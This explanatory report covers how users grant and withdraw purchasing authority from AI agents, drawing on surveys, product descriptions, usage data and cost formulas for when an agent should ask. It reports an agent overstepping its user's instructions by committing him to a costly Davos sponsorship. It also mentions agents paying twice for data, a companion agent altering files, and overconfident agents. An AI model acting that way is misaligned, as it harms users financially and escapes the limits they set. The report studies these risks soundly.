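# How users hand control to AI agents that buy, book and trade, and how they take it back

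## What changes when an agent can buy without a final click?

An AI agent is software that runs on a language model and can take actions through tools, websites or accounts as well as answer questions. With a browser, an inbox and a means of payment, it can look for a flight, fill in the airline's form and pay the fare. Most online purchases still end with a person pressing a button, but some agents can now press it for them. The companies that sell these agents have had to decide how customers grant that authority and how they take it back.

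A final confirmation is the user's approval of one specific transaction just before it takes effect. An on-ramp is any step by which a user gives an agent authority to act without a final confirmation. An off-ramp is any means by which the user interrupts the agent, takes over the task, reverses an action or withdraws the authority. Many on-ramps are standing permissions, which are rules the user sets in advance for a whole class of actions, such as "renew any subscription that costs less than $10". The payments industry calls a purchase "human-not-present" when an agent completes it while the user is away, under limits the user approved earlier.

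### A speaking slot in Davos

In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos and went to bed, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Overnight the agent searched for people connected to the event, texted them and, after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, got him a slot. It also agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly €4,000 just to attend.

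The Times reported that the agent had gone against Heyneman's original instructions. That would make the deal a case of overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or would have allowed. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Andrew Lee, whose company makes Tasklet, the product Heyneman used, suggested instead that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. A final confirmation would have caught the problem in either case.

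A confirmation request would have shown Heyneman the words "corporate sponsorship" and a price, and he would have noticed that this was not the item he had sent the agent to get. Confirmation therefore lets the user check the item. It also makes consent specific, because the user agrees to particular terms at a particular moment, whereas the original request left the terms open. Finally, it shows who is responsible. If Heyneman had approved the sponsorship, the organisers could have pointed to his answer, but all they had was an agreement he had never seen. Asking him would have meant waiting until morning, which was probably tolerable here but would not be for a bargain that lasts an hour.

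For the purpose of control, a purchase begins when the agent can commit the user to something. In this story, the agent bound its user to a price in a conversation, before any payment, so a spending cap on a card would not have helped. Lee's own advice, to let an agent draft any number of emails but stop it from sending one without checking first, fits this case better.

### Five levels of autonomy

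Some designs fall between a tool that waits for orders and an agent that negotiates overnight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts them by the role left to the user. The paper describes one agent at every level, with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

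| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | Controls the design must include |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and leads the work | Planning stays with the user; the agent acts only on command or after approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user edits, then works in parallel with the user | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
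| 3. Consultant | Does most of the planning and the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Ways to collect detailed feedback, beyond a simple approval |
| 4. Approver | Works alone and stops only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Requests for approval of consequential actions; conditions for approval that the user can adjust |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report while the user can follow an activity log | An emergency off switch |

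If the task were buying a plane ticket instead of producing the report, the user would still give final confirmation up to level 4, but not at level 5.

Users lose some controls as an agent's autonomy rises. A level 2 agent must let the user take over the work directly. A level 3 agent may not. The user can pause it, comment and ask for changes, but must rely on the agent to make them. At level 5, the user has only an off switch. That may be enough for research, since the user can discard a bad report. It is a poor safeguard for shopping, because turning the agent off prevents further purchases but doesn't reverse one it has already made.

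Feng and colleagues argue that the developer decides an agent's level of autonomy, separately from what the agent is able to do. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, and a weak one can have a great deal if its task is narrow and simple. They define agency separately, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, yet it may run all day without supervision. Giving a shopping agent a payment card adds agency, while the rule about when it must ask the user sets its autonomy, so the two need separate decisions.

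Lee told CBS News that agents today are fully capable of shopping for people, but that his company does not yet recommend using them for it because they are hard to trust. If Feng and colleagues are right, the final confirmation will stay until somebody chooses to remove it, however much the model improves.

Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and capability works well as an account of what a developer can choose, but it seems less clear in the test they propose for measuring autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user. If the agent passes a chosen threshold on all of them, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the evaluator adds the approvals typical of level 4, then the consultation typical of level 3, and so on until it passes. But a stronger model needs less help, so an upgrade could raise an agent's measured level even if its developer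 hadn't changed the rules for when it asks the user. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy.

They also point out that a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one easy approval, which is a reason not to put too much weight on the gap between the two levels. A confirmation that nobody reads serves none of the purposes it would have served for Heyneman.

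### Kasbah and the argument over delegation

People were handing purchases to software long before language models. *Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) describes a web marketplace, built at the MIT Media Lab, where users created agents to buy and sell goods for them. The agents used no artificial intelligence techniques. A seller entered a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The agent started at the desired price and lowered it as the deadline approached, following a linear, quadratic or cubic curve that the seller had picked. A buying agent did the reverse, raising its offer towards the buyer's maximum.

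The arithmetic is simple enough for a user to predict. If the desired price is $p_0$, the floor is $p_1$ and the time allowed is $T$, a curve of this kind asks

$$p(t) = p_0 - (p_0 - p_1)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^k$$

at time $t$, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 or 3. In one of their examples an agent offers an ace of spades at 100 with a floor of 50. Halfway to the deadline the linear version would ask 75, while the cubic version would still be holding out for 93.75.

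Kasbah also let users hand over control and take it back. They could change the prices and the deadline at any time, and could look up which agents theirs had talked to and what those agents had offered. When creating an agent, they could choose whether it needed their approval before closing a deal.

Chavez and Maes compared using an agent to telling a personal assistant what should happen and trusting the assistant to work out how. Pattie Maes became the best-known advocate of this view. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, instead championed direct manipulation, a style of interface in which people act on visible objects in quick, reversible steps and immediately see the effect of each one. He objected that software acting on its own initiative would leave users unsure what it was doing and less responsible for the result. He and Maes debated the matter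 in public in 1997. The MIT Media Lab acknowledged the difficulty in a slide on agents, writing that users must be able to hand tasks to autonomous software without feeling out of control.

Some of the evidence for Shneiderman's worry came from Maes's own laboratory. On 30 October 1996, her group ran a revised Kasbah for six hours at an industry symposium. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues describe the event in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. About 200 participants received a few objects and some toy money, set up agents at 20 kiosks and went back to the talks. The agents could close deals themselves. When one agent accepted another's offer, the deal bound both sides, and the users learned of it afterwards by pager.

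Before the event, Chavez and colleagues deliberately simplified the agents because early tests suggested that people felt uncomfortable delegating a sale or purchase to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict. They concluded that user acceptance, more than AI technology, might limit how sophisticated such agents could be, especially when the agents could complete transactions. During the event, users seemed to have little trouble understanding what their agents were doing. Some created three agents with different strategies to sell the same object, to check that each behaved as promised.

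This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers used toy money to avoid upsetting anyone if things went wrong, though they thought real money would not have changed the experiment fundamentally. That is hard to accept, because a careless participant could lose at most part of a bottle of wine, which cost 70 units at the end of the day, and if the other party to a deal failed to appear, the organisers completed it from their own stock. About halfway through the day, agents that seemed unlikely to succeed began paging their users to suggest raising the maximum offer. The limit stayed in place until the user walked to a kiosk and changed it.

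In *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, Guttman, Moukas and Maes, from the same group, later tried to explain when delegation makes sense. They argue that the case for using an agent is stronger when it saves more time and money, when missing an opportunity would matter more, when preferences are easy to express, and when a poor decision would do little harm. Buying a discounted pair of headphones fits all of these conditions, but a speaking slot at Davos was hard to specify and expensive to get wrong.

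### Muse and Amazon's auto-buy

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse in the United States as a personal agent that works through its own browser and the user's connected apps. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, but according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it asks for approval before sending an email or making a purchase. For the British release in November, Meta said that the user must approve every purchase. Muse shows exactly what it is about to do and waits for approval. For other tasks, the user can grant a standing permission and choose how long it lasts.

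A separate system, Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. If a shop does not accept Link, the digital wallet that Muse uses, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Users can watch Muse browse and take over at any point, read a record of what it has done and plans to do, and disconnect any service.

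Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, can complete one kind of purchase without a final approval. In an example from Amazon, a customer says "Buy these headphones when they're $75 or less", and when the price drops the assistant buys them with the customer's default payment method. The customer approves the purchase once, when setting it up. When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested the feature, while the assistant was still called Rufus, the customer had to confirm the pricing details and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy".

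Volvoikar (2026) reported in May, in *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop*, that auto-buy also requires a Prime membership, covers only items that Amazon itself fulfils, and gives the customer 24 hours to cancel. In its fuller description from the Rufus period, Amazon said cancellation was free and a request stayed active for six months unless the customer withdrew it. Its autumn 2026 descriptions do not repeat those terms, so the six-month period in particular may have changed. Amazon also said customers saved an average of 20% per purchase, though that figure partly reflects their own targets, since they name the discount they are waiting for.

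Auto-buy is a very low-risk form of human-not-present purchase. The customer has already chosen the exact product, so most of the checking is done before the agent starts, and the price limit covers most of the rest. But nobody checks again whether the customer still wants the product. Someone who asks for headphones in May and gets a pair as a birthday present in July has to remember to cancel, or notice the message when the order goes through.

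Muse therefore buys nothing if its user never answers, whereas Amazon ships the parcel if the customer misses the notification. Muse users can miss a short-lived bargain while they are asleep, and the safeguard relies on them reading what they approve. Meta's executives told Axios they knew that constant requests lead people to approve by reflex, which is why Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks go ahead.

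Amazon lets its assistant pay without a final confirmation when the customer has picked the item and the price, but a person still has to review items the assistant picks. For example, customers can set up Scheduled Actions, such as restocking pet food or adding healthy snacks for the children each month. The assistant researches the products, then sends a notification or fills a cart for the customer to review before checking out.

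## How much authority do people give agents, and does it grow with experience?

The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries online between 7 and 22 January 2026. Asked how much they would let a shopping agent do alone, most set roughly the same limit as Amazon does. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) sorts the answers by how much the agent would do.

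| What the agent would do | Accenture's example | Share who would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a specific instruction, such as reordering a product or renewing a subscription | Returning a pair of shoes | 74% |
| Choose within a budget and preferences, with the customer's approval before payment | A family holiday under $2,000 | 32% |
| Choose and pay within limits, with no further approval | The weekly groceries, for up to $200 | 9% |

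*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites two figures secondhand from a news story: 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would allow an autonomous purchase. The routine tasks include renewing and reordering, which also cost money, so the bigger difference is whether the customer or the agent chooses what to buy.

Accenture's report also opens with a different 74% figure, the share of people who would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. This measures only relative trust, so it could include people who wouldn't let either one buy anything for them.

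For each stage of a purchase, Accenture offered four answers: handling it alone, working with the agent, checking the agent's decision before it acts, or "Personal AI agent handles completely, no need for me to be involved". Wright and colleagues report that 12% were open to full autonomy at the payment stage. Openness to autonomous buying was highest for recurring services such as insurance and utilities, at 12.5%, compared with 8.6% for groceries and other routine supplies and roughly 7% to 8% for travel, fashion and electronics.

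Other surveys also find few people ready to let an agent buy. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 American consumers in January. Even for cheap things like household supplies, no more than 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision, though 31% would let it narrow the options. With so few respondents, the true share could easily be 8% or 14% rather than 11%.

Visa commissioned a Harris Poll of 2,065 US adults, conducted from 26 to 28 May 2026. Visa (2026) announced in September that 23% trusted generative AI to handle payment transactions on their behalf, while 61% would trust Visa to handle transactions by agents. The announcement paraphrases both questions rather than quoting them. Forestell (2026), Visa's product chief, presents the difference in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* as a jump in trust once Visa secures the transaction.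 But people can trust Visa to process a payment without wanting an agent to start one, which could also explain the difference.

All these answers concern an imagined agent. Respondents were not considering a particular item, price or returns policy, and Forestell himself writes that the vast majority of agent shopping so far has kept a person in the loop. The percentages are therefore less believable than the order of the answers, which shows that people are much happier to have an agent search than decide. Accenture also found that 31% said they would feel more comfortable with autonomous agents after trying cheap, low-risk purchases, but they were guessing about their own future behaviour.

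### Automatic approval in Claude Code

The most detailed evidence of how the authority people give agents changes with experience comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had it approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

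More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

Automatic approval and interruptions can rise together because automatic approval changes how people supervise an agent. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so rarely needs to interrupt. With automatic approval on, the user gets no such request and has to step in while the agent is working.

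This probably isn't the whole explanation, as some rough arithmetic suggests. Suppose users interrupt $m$ per cent of turns when they approve actions by hand and $a$ per cent when approval is automatic, and that experience changes only the mix, from 20% automatic to 40%. Then

$$0.8m + 0.2a = 5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6m + 0.4a = 9,$$

which gives $m = 1$ and $a = 21$. Users would have to interrupt automatic turns 21 times as often as the others. That is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also attempt harder tasks or get better at spotting trouble, and Anthropic allows for both.

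The rise may also partly reflect which users stayed. The figures, which Anthropic published in February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent even when nothing has gone wrong. In Anthropic's data, users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, typically by sending a correction once the agent had finished.

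Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight, and that some of them actively monitor the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, gives some reason to doubt this. It found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that users who delegate more usually compensate by watching more closely.

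Newer usage data will be harder to interpret because it will count people who never changed their settings among those who stopped approving actions by hand. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer as the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Why spending may be different

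Anthropic warns that the pattern may not carry over to other fields. Developers can test code, compare it with the old version and review it before release, and they can often restore the old version if the new one is bad. A shopper can't try on a pair of shoes until the agent has bought them. Correcting the agent in *SWE-chat* took another prompt, but correcting a purchase means returning it, perhaps paying postage, and there may be no remedy if the sale was final.

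Experience also builds up more slowly with shopping agents than with coding agents. A developer can get through 750 sessions in a few months, but someone whose agent buys one thing a week would need more than 14 years to reach 750 purchases. Some purchases, such as a repeat order of printer paper, are closer to code because they are easy to check and reverse. If the Claude Code pattern appears in shopping, it will probably appear first in purchases like these.

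But people don't follow this logic when they say what they would delegate. In Accenture's survey, they were most willing to delegate recurring services. These include insurance, where a customer may not discover a gap in cover until they make a claim. Wright and colleagues argue that people hand over purchases that feel like a hassle and keep the ones that carry personal meaning. If so, people will be keen to delegate some of the purchases whose mistakes take longest to discover.

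### Widening authority one category at a time

Graduated autonomy is meant to base an agent's authority on its track record. At first, the shopper confirms every purchase. After several good purchases in one category, such as cat food from a familiar shop, the agent may reorder without asking, up to a set price. Everything else still needs confirmation. If the agent then orders the wrong food, the shopper must confirm purchases in that category again.

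Forestell expects the market to develop in a similar order, with consumers accepting full autonomy only after agents have made purchases reliably under human supervision. *Trust Ceilings*, an opinion piece for product teams on tianpan.co, recommends offering several levels of autonomy and showing users clearly what they can still undo. It also advises companies not to widen an agent's authority just because they have upgraded the model. Users learned to trust the old model by seeing how it failed, and the new one may fail differently.

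It takes a long run of good purchases to show that an agent rarely makes mistakes. If each order independently has a chance $p$ of going wrong, the chance of $n$ good orders in a row is $(1-p)^n$. An agent that gets a quarter of its orders wrong would still have about a 6% chance of getting ten right in a row. Thirty good orders would make an error rate above 10% unlikely, but at one order a month that takes two and a half years. Most shoppers won't wait that long, so they have to rely largely on the price limit to keep any mistake affordable.

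A list of approvals isn't enough to show that an agent has a good record. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so a run of approvals may show only that the user approved them without checking. Returns, cancellations and changes the user made before approving would be better evidence of how well the agent did.

Categories are only a rough guide to what a particular person wants. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Much of the rest may come from developers being cautious about different things. If a shop let every customer's agent buy groceries after the same number of orders, that would be too slow for some customers and too fast for others.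 This is one reason to learn each person's limits from examples of their decisions.

Some people already set such limits themselves. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten users who had built or modified AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends or partners) and given them abilities such as using tools or activating themselves on a schedule. Six had no previous programming experience. One woman let her companion act freely in its established functions but required it to ask for confirmation at the end of a takeaway order. Another restricted her companion to read-only access after finding that it had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection.

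In the first case, the woman kept a fixed boundary around spending, which she attributed to how controllable the technology was, even though she was close to the agent. In the second, the woman narrowed the agent's authority after an error. Neither woman described giving the agent more authority after a good record, which is the part of graduated autonomy that most needs evidence. The sample is also small and unusual. All ten participants were women recruited through one social media platform, and nine described their agents as romantic partners.

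### Permissions that people forget to close

In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, argues that people will expand an agent's permissions to solve one problem and then forget to restrict them again. The agent keeps access it no longer needs, and an attacker who manipulates the agent can use that access too.

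Under graduated autonomy, users can forget to take authority back, because they widen it when they want something done and nothing reminds them to narrow it afterwards, except perhaps an error they notice. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing permission for shell commands, and Anthropic reported that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Some users surely still needed them, so the figures don't prove that anyone forgot to remove one, but they do show that standing permissions build up easily.

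Mauriello proposes that agents' permissions expire. He expects banks to let customers link an agent to an account and then to withdraw its permissions automatically after a time. He thinks providers have to supply such controls because users can't be relied on to withdraw permissions themselves, but he offers no data on how well this works. Muse's time-limited permissions and Amazon's early auto-buy requests already use part of this approach.

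If a user forgets about a permission that has no expiry date, the agent can go on buying. When a forgotten permission expires, the cat food doesn't arrive, which is annoying but easy to notice and fix. Permission to book a trip can end when the trip does, but it is harder to choose an expiry date for a household order, which has no natural end. If the period is too short, the user gets frequent renewal requests and may start approving them unread. A renewal notice that listed what the agent had bought since the last one would at least give the user something to check.

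An expiry date does not restrict what an agent buys before the permission ends. A permission that ended the next morning would not have prevented Heyneman's Davos sponsorship. He would also have needed to limit what his agent could agree to, and such limits are hard for users to write. Shimizu and colleagues cite an experiment in which rules people wrote themselves protected them less well than approving each action.

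## Which purchases should an agent make without asking?

Users who find limits hard to write could instead have the agent assess each purchase and ask only when a question is worth the interruption. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out how software could make that choice. Writing two years after Maes and Shneiderman's debate, he wanted to combine automation with direct manipulation instead of choosing between them.

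His test case was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled one in.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz begins with the choice between acting and doing nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the user has a particular goal, such as scheduling a meeting. The software either acts ($A$) or doesn't ($\neg A$), and the user either has the goal ($G$) or doesn't ($\neg G$), so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility $u$, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. The expected utilities of the two choices are

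$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

The software should act when $EU(A)$ is larger. The two are equal at the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{h}{h+b},$$

where $h = u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)$ is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, and $b = u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)$ is the benefit of acting when they do. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the software should act whenever the goal is more likely than not. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it should hold off until it is 90% sure.

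Asking the user first is a third option. If the user doesn't want the action, a question is usually less annoying than the action would be. If the user does want it, being asked is usually slightly worse than getting the result straight away. Adding this option creates two thresholds, so the software does nothing when $p$ is low, asks when $p$ is in the middle and acts when $p$ is high.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, so it should act more readily. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

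LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the user could close an unwanted calendar window. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a payment card, although its mistakes can be expensive.

### What a question is worth

For purchases, dollars can stand in for utilities. Suppose a wanted purchase is worth $B$ to the user beyond its price, a wrong one costs them $L$, and a question costs them $c$ in time and attention. Here $p$ is the chance that the user wants this purchase. Suppose also, for now, that the user always answers correctly. The three options are then worth:

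- $pB - (1-p)L$ if the agent buys without asking
- $pB - c$ if it asks first
- $0$ if it does nothing

Buying without asking beats asking when

$$(1-p)L < c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

The term $(1-p)L$ is the expected loss that asking would prevent. $B$ doesn't affect the choice between buying and asking, because the user gets a wanted item either way. It only affects whether the agent should raise the purchase at all, since asking beats doing nothing when $p > c/B$. If a question costs \$2 and a wanted purchase is worth \$20, the agent shouldn't ask about purchases that the user has less than a 10% chance of wanting.

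With $c$ still at \$2, an agent should book a \$180 nonrefundable hotel room without asking only if it is at least 98.9% sure the booking is right. For a \$180 pair of shoes that costs \$10 to return, 80% is enough, because the threshold depends on how much money a wrong purchase would lose, which can be much less than the price.

The formula resembles a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of $c$, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that such a classifier doesn't need an exact estimate of that chance. With a threshold of 80%, it makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%. This tolerance helps an agent buying returnable shoes much more than one booking the hotel, which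 has to distinguish 98% from 99%.

Agents can also ask questions that don't have a yes-or-no answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model list possible questions, estimate how likely each answer is, and work out how good its best choice would be after hearing it. The value of a question $q$ is

$$VoI(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V_y - V_0,$$

where $V_0$ is the value of the best choice now and $V_y$ the value of the best choice after answer $y$. The agent asks the question with the highest value, provided that value exceeds $c$. For an agent that would otherwise buy, a request for confirmation has a value of exactly $(1-p)L$, but a question about travel dates might be worth more.

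Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Fixed confidence thresholds could do nearly as well, but only after the researchers had tuned them to each task and each penalty for asking. In one test, the best fixed threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 when the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.10 points per question. The formula also predicts a lower threshold when the penalty is higher. The method did worse when the penalty was high. At 0.20 points per question it scored −0.96, whereas never asking scored 0.

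Some missing details aren't worth asking about, because the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. If a shopper hasn't mentioned a colour but the shop sells the item only in black, the agent gains little by asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds this idea into a benchmark that values each hidden fact by how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if the fact stayed unknown.

The cost of asking is harder to estimate than the cost of a return. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. The tenth question of the day probably annoys people more than the first. Waiting for an answer can also cost money. If the hotel booking has a \$16 discount that will expire before the user replies, the agent should book when $(1-p) \times 180 < 2 + 16p$, which lowers the threshold for $p$ from 98.9% to about 91%.

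### When the user misses the mistake

Users sometimes approve a purchase without reading the request. Suppose that, when asked, they catch only a share $d$ of wrong purchases. Asking is then worth $pB - (1-p)(1-d)L - c$, and the agent should buy without asking when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L < c.$$

This table shows how sure the agent needs to be, again with a question costing \$2.

| Purchase | User catches every mistake | User catches half | User catches a fifth |
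|---|---|---|---|
| \$180 booking, no refund | 98.9% | 97.8% | 94.4% |
| Purchase that costs \$10 to return | 80% | 60% | 0% |

In the bottom right cell, a question can prevent at most \$2 of expected loss, so it is never worth asking. The right value of $d$ has to come from experiments on how often people catch an agent's overreach. It can't be inferred from an approval rate, because people can approve requests without reading them.

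A low $d$ makes asking less useful, but it doesn't make buying without asking safer. Suppose the agent is 90% sure about the \$180 booking, which is worth \$10 to the user if they want it. Asking a user who catches every mistake is worth \$7. If the user catches only half, asking is worth −\$2 and buying without asking is worth −\$9, so the agent should do neither. User inattention is a good reason both to let agents buy cheap, returnable items without asking and to keep them away from expensive final sales.

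*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a related result about a robot that is designed to help a person but is uncertain what the person wants. The robot can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. If the person always chooses what is best for them, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person will block only the actions that would harm them. This holds however confident the robot is, but the basic game has no penalty for waiting. Similarly, under the purchase formula, buying without asking is never better than asking when $c = 0$.

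The result changes when the person makes mistakes, because a robot that is almost certain it is right can then do better by going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Their model also allows for people who block actions that would have helped them. If users wrongly refuse a share $r$ of the purchases they want, asking loses them a further $prB$ on average, and the agent should buy without asking when $(1-p)dL < c + prB$.

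### Where the probability comes from

All of this depends on $p$, and an agent's estimate of it can be badly wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks predicted a 77% chance of success. If a shopping agent were equally overconfident about a purchase that costs \$8 to return, its 77% estimate would be above the 75% threshold, so it would buy without asking. The expected loss would be \$6.24, about three times the cost of the question.

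In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) found the same problem in tasks that included shopping in a simulated store. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the task and the prompt. Matsnev also had models rate how incomplete each request was and ask for clarification when the rating reached 0.5. Half of the shopping requests had details such as colour or material removed. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of these, while GLM-4.7 asked about 83%. Newer models may do better, but a company can't assume that a capable model will notice what the customer left out.

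Training can improve these estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used recordings of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempting tasks in the same simulated store. Hathidara measured how often a step from a successful attempt got a higher confidence score than a step from a failed one. The rate was 46% before training, slightly worse than guessing, and 85% after training on how the attempts turned out. A formula that used only the position of the step and the length of the model's output reached 80%, but the confidence scores still helped distinguish successful attempts from failed ones after Hathidara removed the part those two features explained.

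An agent can use a good ranking to judge which of two purchases is riskier, but the formula requires the actual probability. In a live simulation of household tasks, Hathidara's training cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to under 12. An error of that size might be tolerable when the threshold is 80%, but it is too large for the hotel booking, where the agent has only 1.1 points to spare. For expensive purchases that the user can't reverse, the agent therefore needs stronger grounds than its own confidence, such as the user having already chosen the exact product and price.

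### Fit and permission

Shimizu and colleagues argue that even a very good estimate of a user's preferences isn't enough to decide whether an agent may buy a product. They separate fit, which is how well a product matches those preferences, from permission, which is how far the agent may go without asking. Suppose a shopper hates stiff, narrow shoes and the agent finds a discounted pair with a wide toe. The shoes match the shopper's preferences very well, but whether the agent should buy them without asking also depends on whether the reviews confirm the width, whether the shopper can return them and how much they cost.

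Agents can also misjudge whether they have permission to pay, even when they have found the right product. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), agents with digital wallets bought data from simulated sellers. When sellers requested a second payment for data the agents had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters, although the client had no reason to pay twice.

A person's authorization line is the furthest step they would let an agent take without asking, given particular evidence. Shimizu and colleagues give it three positions: don't buy, confirm first and buy automatically. They asked people where they would put the line, whereas the cost formula calculates where it should be.

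They started with real shoppers' Amazon reviews, looking for people who had raised the same concern, such as fit, about at least two purchases. For hotels, they took typical concerns from guests' reviews. They then wrote a favourable case for each shopper or traveller, in which the product matched the person's taste, the available information settled their concern, and the price was well below their limit. They varied this case by changing one thing at a time. The last column of the table, which is not from their study, gives the part of the cost formula that each change would affect.

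| Factor | Favourable case | Less favourable case | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product evidence | Information that settles the person's concern | Reviews that disagree, or no information | $p$ |
| Reversibility | 30-day returns for about \$8 postage, or free cancellation | Final sale or non-refundable room | $L$ |
| Price | 60% of the person's limit | 90% of the limit (they also tried 12% and 35%) | $L$, if the person can't return it |
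| Urgency | In stock | Low stock | $c$ |

Other versions had a poor match to the person's taste, an unexplained bargain from a seller with no ratings, or two problems at once. Each of the ten shoppers and five hotel guests had 18 versions, for a total of 270 cases. Fifteen annotators played the customer and chose the furthest action they would let the agent take without confirmation. One labelled every case, and the others labelled 60 each. Shimizu and colleagues then gave the cases to 16 models from four companies.

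### What people allowed

Even in the most favourable case, annotators withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 labels, choosing to confirm first in 33 and not to buy at all in four. Two of the annotators also wrote the study, but the figure was similar without them (25 of 45). Across all cases, annotators allowed automatic purchase twice as often for hotels (50%) as for fashion (25%).

That is a lot of caution for something that costs \$8 to return. For someone who was 95% sure they wanted the item, buying without asking risks an average loss of 40 cents (5% of \$8), so a question is worthwhile only if they value the effort of answering it at less than that. Some annotators may have been less sure, or may have counted the nuisance of returning the item. But they could also choose "confirm first" without any agent then interrupting them. The instructions warned against being too timid as well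 as too reckless, but a warning is a weak substitute for being interrupted repeatedly. Real customers might well accept fewer confirmations than these annotators requested.

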